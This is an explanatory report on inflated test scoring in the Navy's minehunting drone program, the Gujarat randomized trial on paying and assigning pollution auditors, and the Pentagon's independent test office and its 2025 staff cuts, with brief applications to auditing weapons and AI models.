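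In June 2010 the Pentagon let the program continue but withdrew its 2005 production approval, according to the Department of Defense's *RMS December 31, 2010 SAR*. To win a new approval in 2014, the Navy had to get the vehicle to 75 hours, already below the original requirement. It planned three rounds of fixes, numbered v4.1, v4.2 and v4.3. Approval would let the Navy buy 44 more vehicles, starting with two in the 2015 budget.

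It is less clear whether Lockheed's pay depended on the number. Lockheed did the reliability work under a cost-reimbursement contract, and the 2010 analysis describes reliability as a "contractual deliverable". The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for 2011, one of a series of reports to Congress on major programs, mentions an incentive fee plan with "negative incentives". Neither document states that the fee rose or fell with the hours between failures. Lockheed had a more obvious stake in the next production contract. The Navy planned to hold a competition for it, but Defense News' *Official* (2015) cites numerous sources who said only Lockheed had responded.

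The program office had its own stake, since it needed the 75 hours to resume production. Congress received the Navy's figures.

| Vehicle version and trials | Navy's figure (hours) | Test office's figure (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| v4.0, before June 2010 | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| v4.2, trial ending June 2013 | 213.7 | At most half the Navy's figure |
| v4.2, autumn 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| v6.0, as of August 2015 | 39 | 25.0 |

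### How the scoring rule worked

The Navy's figure for autumn 2013, 192.5 hours per mission failure, comes from the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2014). Two vehicles completed 18 missions and accumulated 385 hours, and the Navy counted two mission failures.

DOT&E's annual report for 2013 criticizes the rule behind the Navy's figures on four points:

- The hours included post-mission analysis, when the vehicle was not operating.
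- The vehicle did not have to run under a realistic load.
- Crews could do extra maintenance, provided that they finished within two hours.
- The score left out several critical failures that would have counted in an operational test because they affected the mission.

The test office concluded that these choices had at least doubled the result of the contractor's trial earlier that year. Half of 213.7 is about 107, which is still well above the requirement. At that stage the office accepted that reliability appeared to have grown since 2010, and mainly objected that nobody could know how much it had grown without realistic tests.

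Its estimate for the autumn trials was much more damaging. The office did not publish the hours and failures behind the 31.3 in its annual reports, but we can work out a plausible range. If all 385 of the Navy's hours count, the vehicles must have had about 12 failures instead of two. If each of the 18 missions lasted 14 hours, as the test office assumed elsewhere, the total is 252 hours and about eight failures. If only half the Navy's hours count, there were about six failures. With just two failures, the vehicles could have operated for only 63 hours, or three and a half hours per mission, which is hard to believe. So the excluded failures probably mattered more than the extra hours, although the hours are easier to explain and got more attention.

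Two failures are also very few to base a production decision on. The test office publishes an 80 percent confidence interval with many of its estimates, and the same method applied to the Navy's two failures in 385 hours gives a range of about 72 to 724 hours. Even on the Navy's count, then, the autumn trials did not quite establish 75 hours at that level of confidence. (The earlier trial did, on the Navy's count. Four failures in 855 hours give a range of about 107 to 490.)

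The choice of version also affected the score. The v4.2 vehicles operated from shore, at Lockheed's site in West Palm Beach, because they lacked the structural and communications changes, introduced in v6.0, that were needed to work with the ship. The Navy's best figures therefore came from a version it did not plan to send to sea, in trials that did not include the strain of a ship's crane lifting the vehicle in and out of the water. For similar reasons, the test office refused to approve an operational assessment of v4.2 in early 2014, calling it a wasted effort.

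The test office, DOT&E, also had to make judgments, and it sometimes changed them. Its report for 2014 gave a preliminary figure of 34.6 hours between failures for the first v6.0 vehicles to work from the ship, which implies four failures in about 139 hours. A year later it counted only three failures, which raised the figure by a third, to 46.3 hours. The confidence interval for that test ran from 20.8 to 126.1 hours, so the test alone could not show whether v6.0 met the requirement.

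### The Navy's defense

In 2014 the program office still maintained that the vehicle was well above 75 hours and that the reliability program had been highly successful. Its best argument was that the vehicle had met the criterion set after the 2010 review, under the measure defined for that criterion. This is a stronger position than the Army's in the Sergeant York shoot-off, where the rulings on proximity fuses came after the shooting. The Navy also set the length of its main trial in advance. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2013) gives a plan for 850 hours, and the Navy ran 855, so it did not just stop when the results looked good.

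But a rule can be too generous even if everyone knows it beforehand. Hours of post-mission analysis arguably belong in a score for the whole system, since the computers that sailors use for it are part of the system and can fail too. But the Navy counted those hours in a score for the vehicle, which is on a dock during the analysis and so has no chance to break down at sea.

Leaving out failures that can be repaired quickly is more reasonable, because a crew in a real minefield would fix what it could. The test office largely accepted this. Its figure of 31.3 hours counted only failures that needed help from a shore-based team or a repair depot to correct fully, so problems like blown fuses don't explain why the figure was low.

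None of this is evidence of fraud. The Navy told Congress how many hours and failures it had counted in the autumn trials, and it divided one by the other correctly. But it did not say in that report that the hours included time when the vehicle was out of the water, or that it had left out failures the test office considered critical. A member of Congress who read the report would have had no reason to discount the figure. The two offices could honestly disagree about some of the exclusions, but all the ones the test office identified made the vehicle look better.

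The high score also led the program office to decide, after the trial that ended in June 2013, that the planned third round of fixes was unnecessary. It spent the savings on fitting the system to the ship. Naval Technology's *Remote Minehunting System (RMS) for the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reported that the trial had validated the improved design. If the test office was right, the Navy dropped the fixes while the vehicle was still less than halfway to its target.

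### The 2015 sea trial

From April to August 2015, the Navy operated four v6.0 vehicles from the USS Independence in the final developmental test before operational testing. The ship launched vehicles 24 times and recovered them 18 times. Support boats had to tow them back to port the other six times. Once, communications failed during a launch, and the ship returned to port with the vehicle hanging from its crane because the crew could neither release it nor bring it inside. Shore-based staff did more than 4,000 hours of maintenance to support about 108 hours of minehunting in the trial and the preparations for it.

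On August 3, before the trial ended, the test office's director, Michael Gilmore, sent a memo to the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Frank Kendall. Defense News obtained a copy. Gilmore put the reliability of the whole system, including the sonar, at 18.8 hours and that of the vehicle alone at 25.0 hours. The 75-hour target applied to the vehicle, so 25.0 is the fairer figure to compare with it. He wrote that reliability had "plateaued nearly a decade ago" and urged that the Navy's estimates "not be reported to the Congress or used for any other purpose".

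DOT&E's annual report for 2015 gives enough data to check the final estimates:

| v6.0 trials | Operating hours | Vehicle failures | Hours per vehicle failure | System failures | Hours per system failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the ship, September to October 2014 | 139.0 | 3 | 46.3 | 6 | 23.2 |
| From shore, January to March 2015 | 163.4 | 7 | 23.3 | 8 | 20.4 |
| From the ship, April to August 2015 | 265.7 | 15 | 17.7 | 17 | 15.6 |
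| All trials | 568.1 | 25 | 22.7 | 31 | 18.3 |

A vehicle that averaged 75 hours between failures would have had about eight failures in that time. If failures were independent and occurred at a steady rate, the chance of 25 or more would be less than one in a million, so a few disputed rulings could not account for the difference.

By then the Navy's own estimate had fallen to 39 hours, below the 44.4 hours it had claimed for v4.0 before the reliability program began, so the Navy's figures no longer showed any improvement either. The new version and the harsher conditions aboard ship might explain some of the drop, but they should have affected both offices' scores. The Navy's estimate fell by four-fifths between 2013 and August 2015, while the test office's fell by only a fifth, so most of the Navy's drop probably came from a change in how it counted. USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy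 Over Problems With LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015) reports that Navy officials also told reporters the system had reached up to 45 hours two years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the 192.5 and 213.7 hours they had reported to Congress for the vehicle in 2013, even allowing for failures in the rest of the system.

The Navy now agreed that the vehicles failed too often, but believed that the system could still do its job. Each ship would have a spare vehicle, and the Navy promised more parts, better tools and more training. It also had upgrades that it could not install in time for the trial. The test office replied that the spare was often broken too, and that the ship had lasted an average of only 3.5 days at sea before it lost all use of the system, needed outside help to repair it or had to return to port.

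### Cancellation

Senators John McCain and Jack Reed, who led the Senate Armed Services Committee, cited Gilmore's memo in an August letter asking the Navy to consider other minehunting equipment before going further. The Navy commissioned an independent review in response and cancelled the program in early 2016. It kept the 10 vehicles it had and bought no more. A senior defense official told Defense Daily that this would save $750 million.

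The sonar missed several of its requirements, but it detected mines in the trials, and sometimes the system reported the same mine more than once. Some of the publicity went too far, such as the title of WTKR's *Navy's $700 million mine-hunting drone can't find explosives* (2015), by suggesting that the sonar didn't work. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said "This thing can find mines" and blamed the vehicle's reliability, according to Defense Daily's *In Memo, Top Navy Officials Direct LCS Office, N9 To Develop Mine*.

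According to DOT&E's report for 2016, the Navy explained that it had relied on shore-based test metrics, which gave it a false sense of the vehicle's maturity and led it to send the vehicle to sea too early. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the test office's 31.3 hours also came from trials run from shore. Those trials could reveal the problem when someone scored them strictly.

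The test office could not cancel the program, but its count probably helped delay the next order. In June 2014 it gave its assessment to members of the board that advises on production decisions, and by the end of September Kendall's office had postponed the decision until 2015. Kendall's office later postponed the decision again. The Navy had planned to award the production contract in September 2014, and then in February 2015. Both dates were before the sea trial that lowered the Navy's own estimate to 39 hours. Without the delay, the trial would probably still have exposed the problem, but the Navy might already have been paying for new vehicles.

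## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the tester

The Navy and the test office had different stakes in the minehunter's score, but they also had different jobs and scoring rules, so the case can't show how much the stakes alone changed the count. A randomized trial could show this, but there is no known trial of this kind in defense. The closest one took place mostly among textile mills in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how pollution auditors got their work and their pay, then had other people measure the pollution again to see which auditors had reported it truthfully.

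### Audits sold below cost

The audits began with a 1995 lawsuit by farmers over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, an organization that helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

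Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, or $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who did all the work would have lost money, and Duflo and colleagues infer that many auditors skipped some of the readings. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

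### Four changes to the auditors' terms

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for new rules, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study.
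- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings, typically 10 days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

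Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants had not been warned that this could happen.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from a plant's boiler, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met it, but the colleges found that 59 percent of the same plants exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

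| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors found compliance than the colleges did | 29 points | 5 points |

The main result, in the last row, is that the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old rules, auditors also failed to report that some plants were much cleaner than the limit. This suggests that they were making up numbers, since an auditor who measured properly and then altered the bad results would have had no reason to change the very good ones.

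Part of the gap may also have arisen because plants knew when the auditor was coming, while the colleges arrived unannounced. A plant could have run its filters only on audit days, much as a developer could fly its drone only in calm weather. But that doesn't easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the whole trial and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the rules did not work simply by attracting more honest people. A stricter comparison, which also allows for real differences in pollution, found a difference in the same direction, but it could be due to chance.

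In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution did not clearly change. For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per liter, or twice the legal limit. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The board usually threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities only when readings were far above the limit, so accurate reports posed the greatest risk to these plants.

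The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for much of the difference in emissions between the two groups of plants, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves that difference. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were real, because the plants had histories of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, gives the fall in emissions as 28 percent, but their paper gives it only in standard deviations.

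The reform also did little to stop plants from skipping the audit. Around 30 percent of plants filed no report in a given year under either system, and there are signs that especially dirty plants were skipping the audit under the old rules. A developer that never mentions a bad simulation run is withholding unfavorable results in a similar way.

### How the changes work together

When someone other than the plant assigns the auditor, a reputation for leniency no longer brings in work. The auditor earns the same flat fee from a central pool whether the plant passes or fails, and the fee of 45,000 rupees also covers the cost of measuring. Re-measurement can expose an auditor who invents numbers, and the bonus rewards accuracy directly.

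The higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. Collecting and analyzing the samples cost about 20,000 rupees, and an auditor who skipped that work would have saved the money under either system. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. That difference nearly canceled the saving from inventing the data, and the fear of losing future audits could have made up the rest.

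The other parts also depend on one another. Without re-measurement, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Without random assignment, auditors would still want plants to rehire them, so occasional checks would have less effect. If the fee didn't cover the laboratory bill, an assigned auditor would have a reason to skip the laboratory tests.

The trial can't show which part mattered most because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. Two clues come from outside the randomized comparison. When the accuracy bonus began in 2010, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could be responsible. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms reported more accurately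 at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients. The firms may have realized that someone could check their other work too.

### What governments adopted afterwards

The pollution board approved the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and introduced it only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. But as of 2019, according to 3ie, the board had not introduced on-site re-measurement, the part of the reform that catches invented readings. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports any new measurement of whether the statewide audits are accurate. India's national audit office, the CAG, later reviewed the scheme and complained that the audit reports were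 not public and lacked data on chimney emissions, according to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*.

The researchers also tested having the board inspect plants more often. Their grant report, on the website Grantome, describes a modest improvement in compliance at a high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. More inspections are therefore not an obvious substitute for better incentives.

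India extended the idea nationwide in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued its Environment Audit Rules. The rules require random assignment of auditors but leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They bar auditors from taking gifts or having a financial interest in the company, but Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they don't mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. An auditor's listed duties also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If a government official's report contradicts the auditor's, the official's report prevails, but the provisions on assignment, fees and conduct don't establish random re-measurement. In June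 2026 the environment minister said that the audits would ensure strict adherence to environmental standards, according to ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). The Gujarat results support that claim only if the guidelines fill these gaps.

Better evidence on the effect of assignment alone comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the professional auditors who review their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced their choice with a lottery, which began in each town when the current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Debt repayments rose by 9 percent and budget surpluses by 8 percent, mainly because towns collected more property tax. The effect was larger where the last auditor the mayor chose was in a first term and could still hope for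 reappointment, which suggests that such auditors had been trying to please the mayor. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. In 2019 large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### What would carry over to weapons and AI models

Some of the reform already has a rough counterpart in American defense testing, mostly in operational tests.

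| Part of the reform | Closest defense counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | A service's own test agency runs the operational test | The program office often chooses the laboratory or range for developmental tests |
| Flat pay from a central pool | Government testers earn a salary that doesn't depend on the result | The program usually pays for the test itself |
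| Random re-measurement | The operational test office re-scored the minehunter's trials | It worked from existing trials and did not choose them at random |
| Bonus for accuracy | None known | A bonus would need a trustworthy second result to compare with |

Random assignment works best when there are many qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but a ministry may find only two or three laboratories with the right security clearances and equipment, few enough for a developer to stay on good terms with all of them. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would reduce the number further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the same problem for AI companies and suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit, and that an auditor's pay should never depend on the findings. Expertise also matters. In a later version of the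 Italian study, Vannutelli found larger effects where the assigned auditors were more expert. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit a complicated weapon.

Secrecy makes it harder to get a second reading. The colleges needed access only to a plant's chimney and outlet pipe, but the scientists who reviewed TRW's warhead software worked from signals that the contractors had already processed. Before signing a contract, a buyer can avoid this problem by securing access to the raw logs and the right to rerun the software. Confidentiality can also compromise the testers. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies lessons from other kinds of auditing to AI, warns that technology companies' auditors may be bound by nondisclosure agreements and dependent on the companies for work. It recommends that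 a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. An AI company that decides which assessors get access can choose its own testers, as Gujarat's plants could.

Random checks deter cheating best when there are many results to check, so they work less well when trials are expensive and few. If an auditor invents 10 readings and someone re-measures a random 20 percent of all readings, the chance of checking at least one invented reading is about 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If a contractor misreports one of five missile flights and the government repeats one at random, the chance of repeating the misreported flight is only 20 percent, and the extra flight may cost millions of dollars. A buyer with access to the same version of an AI model can often repeat the whole test cheaply. Re-measurement should therefore work better for AI models and simulations than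 for missiles.

But repeating a test of an autonomous system is harder than resampling a chimney. The Gujarat auditors and the colleges used the same standard methods to measure the same pollutants. A harbor boat may meet different traffic ten days later, or run updated software, so a different result wouldn't prove that the first report was false. Testers can instead score the original recordings a second time, without knowing the first score. This would catch one-sided no-test rulings, but not runs that the developer left out entirely. To catch those, the buyer needs a log that records every run and that the developer can't edit.

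The pollution board's role is the hardest part to transfer to defense. The board didn't profit when a plant passed, and it sometimes punished the worst offenders. A program office often needs the weapon to pass, so if it controlled the central pool, the testers would still work for an interested party. Even accurate findings may not change its decision. The Army bought more Sergeant Yorks after its own evaluators had warned of an extremely high risk. To copy what worked in Gujarat, a ministry would have to give the choice of tester, the test budget and the right to repeat a trial to an office with no stake in the program's survival. Someone outside the program would also have to be willing to stop an order when the results were bad.

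## The Pentagon's independent test office: its powers, record and cuts

Since 1983 the Pentagon has had a test office that is independent of the programs it evaluates. Its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), disagreed with the Army about the Sergeant York and with the Navy about the minehunting vehicle, and both programs were later canceled. In 2025 the Secretary of Defense cut most of the office's staff. A year later the office removed the links to 25 years of its reports from its public website.

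Before 1983, each service tested its own weapons and decided for itself what the results meant. Congress had seen the harm this could do. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* recounts that soldiers and Marines in Vietnam died holding jammed M16 rifles, which the military had rushed to them despite known problems with jamming and ammunition. The Sergeant York was a more recent embarrassment. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent office, according to an August letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

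Congress expanded the office's role after a dispute over the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armored troop carrier. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about its performance, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In 1986 Congress began requiring live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition to see whether the crew would survive. In 1994 it made the office's director responsible for monitoring those tests.

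### What the law protects

Under section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, an operational test is meant to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if it does its job, and its suitability depends on factors such as how often it breaks and whether a unit can keep it running.

The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time, but must tell Congress why. The director is independent of every official responsible for buying weapons and can take a view straight to the Secretary without anyone's approval. (On paper this used to be stronger. Until 1993 the director reported to the Secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.)

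The director's most useful power is approving test plans. The operational test of a major program can't start until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. A program office that wants to fly only on calm days, or to stop after five good shots, therefore needs approval from someone who gains nothing if the system passes.

The director can send observers to the test, and the law bars the contractor's staff from taking part except in jobs they would also do in combat. A related law stops the office from hiring advisers who have worked on the same system, unless the director finds in writing that there are enough safeguards. That restriction would have prevented, or at least complicated, the choice of Nichols Research to review TRW's warhead software. The services must report their operational test results promptly, and the director can see the records behind them.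 Since 2018 those records have included data on the simulations that the services use in operational testing. This access matters more for autonomous systems than for rifles because developers test autonomous systems so often in simulation.

After the test, the director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable. Congress must get the same text as the Secretary, who can attach comments but cannot edit the report. A warning therefore can't be dropped as the report moves up the chain of command, as one was in the Army's own evaluation of the Sergeant York. A 2017 law also lets each military service send Congress its objections within 45 days of the director's annual report.

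This arrangement is close to what the Gujarat experiment's results support, except in how live-fire tests are funded. The Gujarat auditors were paid from a central pool, whereas the U.S. Code requires each weapons program to pay for its own live-fire tests. Managers of a program short of money therefore have a reason to want fewer tests. The Secretary can also waive full live-fire tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

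### What a bad report can't stop

Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the limited early batches, until its initial operational test is complete and Congress has received the director's findings. The Secretary can then order full production even if the director reported that the weapon doesn't work.

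The early batches can still add up to a fleet. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly a thousand of them to the United States and its allies. Test findings that come that late can lead to repairs, but they have little influence on the decision to buy.

Section 139 also bars the Pentagon from giving the director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advising on it. The usual defense, a sensible one, is that a tester who helped run the early trials would later be grading their own work. But the ban also leaves the office without control over the tests that release most milestone payments.

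The office's reach is also limited because the statutory protections apply to major programs, and most autonomous systems start as smaller efforts, often under prototype agreements. The director can close this gap by designating any program as major for the purposes of section 139, but this is only worthwhile if someone in the office has time to follow the program afterwards.

### How often the tests found something

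Two counts give a better idea of the office's record than the famous failures its defenders tend to cite or the famous delays its critics cite, though neither count measures quite the right thing.

In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed developmental testing because so many weapons were failing the operational tests that follow it. About half of the programs that had entered initial operational tests in the preceding years had not proved both effective and suitable, even though program officials had declared them ready. The board blamed much of this on poor reliability and on weak engineering early in development. Some of the faults may have been known before the operational tests began. A program sometimes enters its operational test with problems that everyone involved knows about, because the date is fixed and the budget depends on keeping it.

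The critics' best point is that if developmental tests have already exposed a fault, a second test adds expense and reveals nothing new. A test is worth its cost C if p × q × S is larger than C, where p is the chance that it reveals a serious fault the decision-makers didn't know about, q is the chance that they act on it, and S is what they save by acting. Suppose a test costs $30 million, including the cost of delay, and q is one half. If p is also one half, the test pays for itself when acting on the result would save more than $120 million. If earlier tests have already caught four out of five of those faults, p falls to 0.1 and the saving has to exceed $600 million.

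Even that higher bar is not very high for a major weapon. Officials expected to save $3 billion by stopping the Sergeant York and $750 million by stopping the minehunter, although both are cases in which the oversight system worked, so they make it look better than it is. The critics also treat a fault as known once anyone knows about it. The Navy had known since 2005 that its minehunting vehicle was unreliable, but in 2013 it still reported to Congress that the vehicle ran 192.5 hours between failures. When the people who know about a fault have a reason to play it down, an independent test that only confirms it can still make officials more likely to act.

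In a 2015 GAO study, military service officials named 42 programs in which they'd had a significant dispute with the test office, about 9 percent of the 454 it had overseen in the previous five fiscal years. GAO examined 10 of the 42 closely and judged the office's concerns valid in all 10. Some of the disputes had added cost or time, but not much. The services had a strong incentive to report their disputes, so 42 is unlikely to be a serious undercount of open ones, though it would leave out any program that accepted a longer test to avoid a dispute.

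None of this has ended the complaint. Members of Congress tried to abolish the office in the defense bill for fiscal 1996. A draft provision for fiscal 2015 would have required the office to ensure that its work did not "unnecessarily impede" schedules or raise costs. Both attempts failed. When Congress later took up reform of weapons buying, the House Armed Services Committee set out to scrutinize people who might slow things down and started with the test office, according to Defense Daily's *Gilmore*. Michael Gilmore, then the director, answered that testers could not give up rigor to save time and money.

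Other critics consider the office too weak. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the military personnel who run the tests "ultimately answer to the service" that wants the weapon. Winslow Wheeler, a former budget analyst for GAO and the Senate, thinks the annual reports have become much less critical since Gilmore's time. If Wheeler is right, a mild report today is weaker evidence that a weapon works than a mild report was in 2014.

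### The reorganization of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate every function that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. The order cut its authorized civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, and ended all contractor support within a week.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and that he estimated savings of $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech at the National War College, he argued more broadly for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

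Soldiers who face drones without any defense are also at risk, and a flawed interceptor this year may save more lives than a good one in three years. That is a reason to buy a weapon sooner and accept its faults, but not to know less about them. A commander who has to use a flawed weapon needs that information more than most.

Sources told Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, that the cut was at least partly triggered by the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's proposed missile shield. A defense official told CNN (2025) that the office never meant to slow the project and only wanted to make sure it worked. These accounts are anonymous, and Hegseth's stated reasons don't mention Golden Dome. If the sources are right, the Pentagon cut the office at least partly to avoid bad news about a system it was buying,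 before any tests had taken place.

GAO's review of the reorganization, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), came out on June 30, 2026. It includes the number of authorized civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
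| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

(The May column falls 37 short of 126. The office also closed two whole directorates, one for communications networks, space and missile defense and one for policy and emerging technologies, and those may account for some of the difference.)

The office was back up to 45 posts by September 2025, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare regained one of the 15 posts it had lost. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the cuts came in stages, with six layoff notices between June and October 2025, until a stopgap budget law paused layoffs across the government.

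The office also lost seniority in its dealings with the military services. Its civilian deputy directors had ranked roughly equal to a two-star general, but non-supervisory staff from the grade just below now do those jobs in addition to their own. These staff can reach the same conclusions about a weapon, but senior officers will find them easier to ignore.

### Fewer programs, and fewer people for each

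The office's oversight list names the programs it follows. The list held 237 programs in fiscal 2021, 243 in 2022, 266 in 2023 and 265 in 2024. In 2025 it fell to 173. (Other counts differ. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has the list falling from 251 to 152, and Breaking Defense took 173 to be the number before the removals. GAO's yearly series came from the office's own data.)

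Not all of the 92 missing programs were dropped because of the cut. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. That last reason is hard to judge from outside, because an office with a quarter of its posts left has a reason to decide that fewer programs need oversight.

The office's list of programs shrank proportionally less than its staff. In 2024 the office had about two programs for each authorized civilian post. With 173 programs, it had nearly six per post when there were 30 posts and almost four when there were 45. This is a crude measure, since some posts are administrative and military officers work there too, but it fits what the staff told GAO. The action officers, who each follow particular weapons, described taking on more programs than they could handle and programs in fields they didn't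 know, such as electronic warfare.

The office's coverage is thinnest among programs designed to move quickly. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for prototyping and fielding equipment within a few years, without many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave the office $10.6 million to monitor more of these programs. As of February 2026, the office was monitoring 15 of roughly 110. Action officers worried that the services could use this route, or other rapid prototyping routes, to avoid operational and live-fire tests altogether. GAO reported this concern but did not establish that any service had done so.

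The reorganization also removed the outside analysts. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the government, had provided much of the office's statistical help and kept the Pentagon's raw test data. When work on its contract stopped, the office's staff had trouble getting those data for about two months. The office had needed raw data to recount the minehunter's failures. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store. Staff also lost some of the secure rooms where they read classified material.

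GAO's evidence about the consequences of the cuts is limited. Much of it comes from the action officers, who have an interest in a larger office. GAO also found a risk, but did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would have caught. That is only mildly reassuring, because the shortfalls GAO warned about are "undocumented" and nobody can list them until something goes wrong in use.

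### What Congress did about it

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Until September 30, 2027, it also forbids the Pentagon to shrink, merge or give away seven of the office's programs, including its cyber assessments, its work on aircraft survivability and its center for testing countermeasures. The Secretary can lift the ban for an individual program by sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

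Another section of the act requires the director to assess in each annual report the command-and-control system for homeland missile defense. That covers much of what Golden Dome's software would have to do, so Congress in effect made the office responsible for the subject again.

Section 904 does not restore any of the lost posts, and it gives the Secretary a lot of discretion over what staffing is "sufficient". The law already provided for sufficient staff before 2025, and that did not prevent the cut. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. It is hard to see how the office could perform the same duties on a third of its budget unless it had been wasting most of its money, and the Pentagon has not published an analysis showing that it was. Congress also wanted a report on how the reorganization had affected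 testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had still not delivered it in May 2026.

The next defense bill may go further. The House version, which passed 216 to 212 in July 2026, contains a section on the office's deputy directors. The Senate had not passed its own bill by September 18, when POGO (2026) expected House and Senate negotiators to start work on a common text.

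### Twenty-five years of reports

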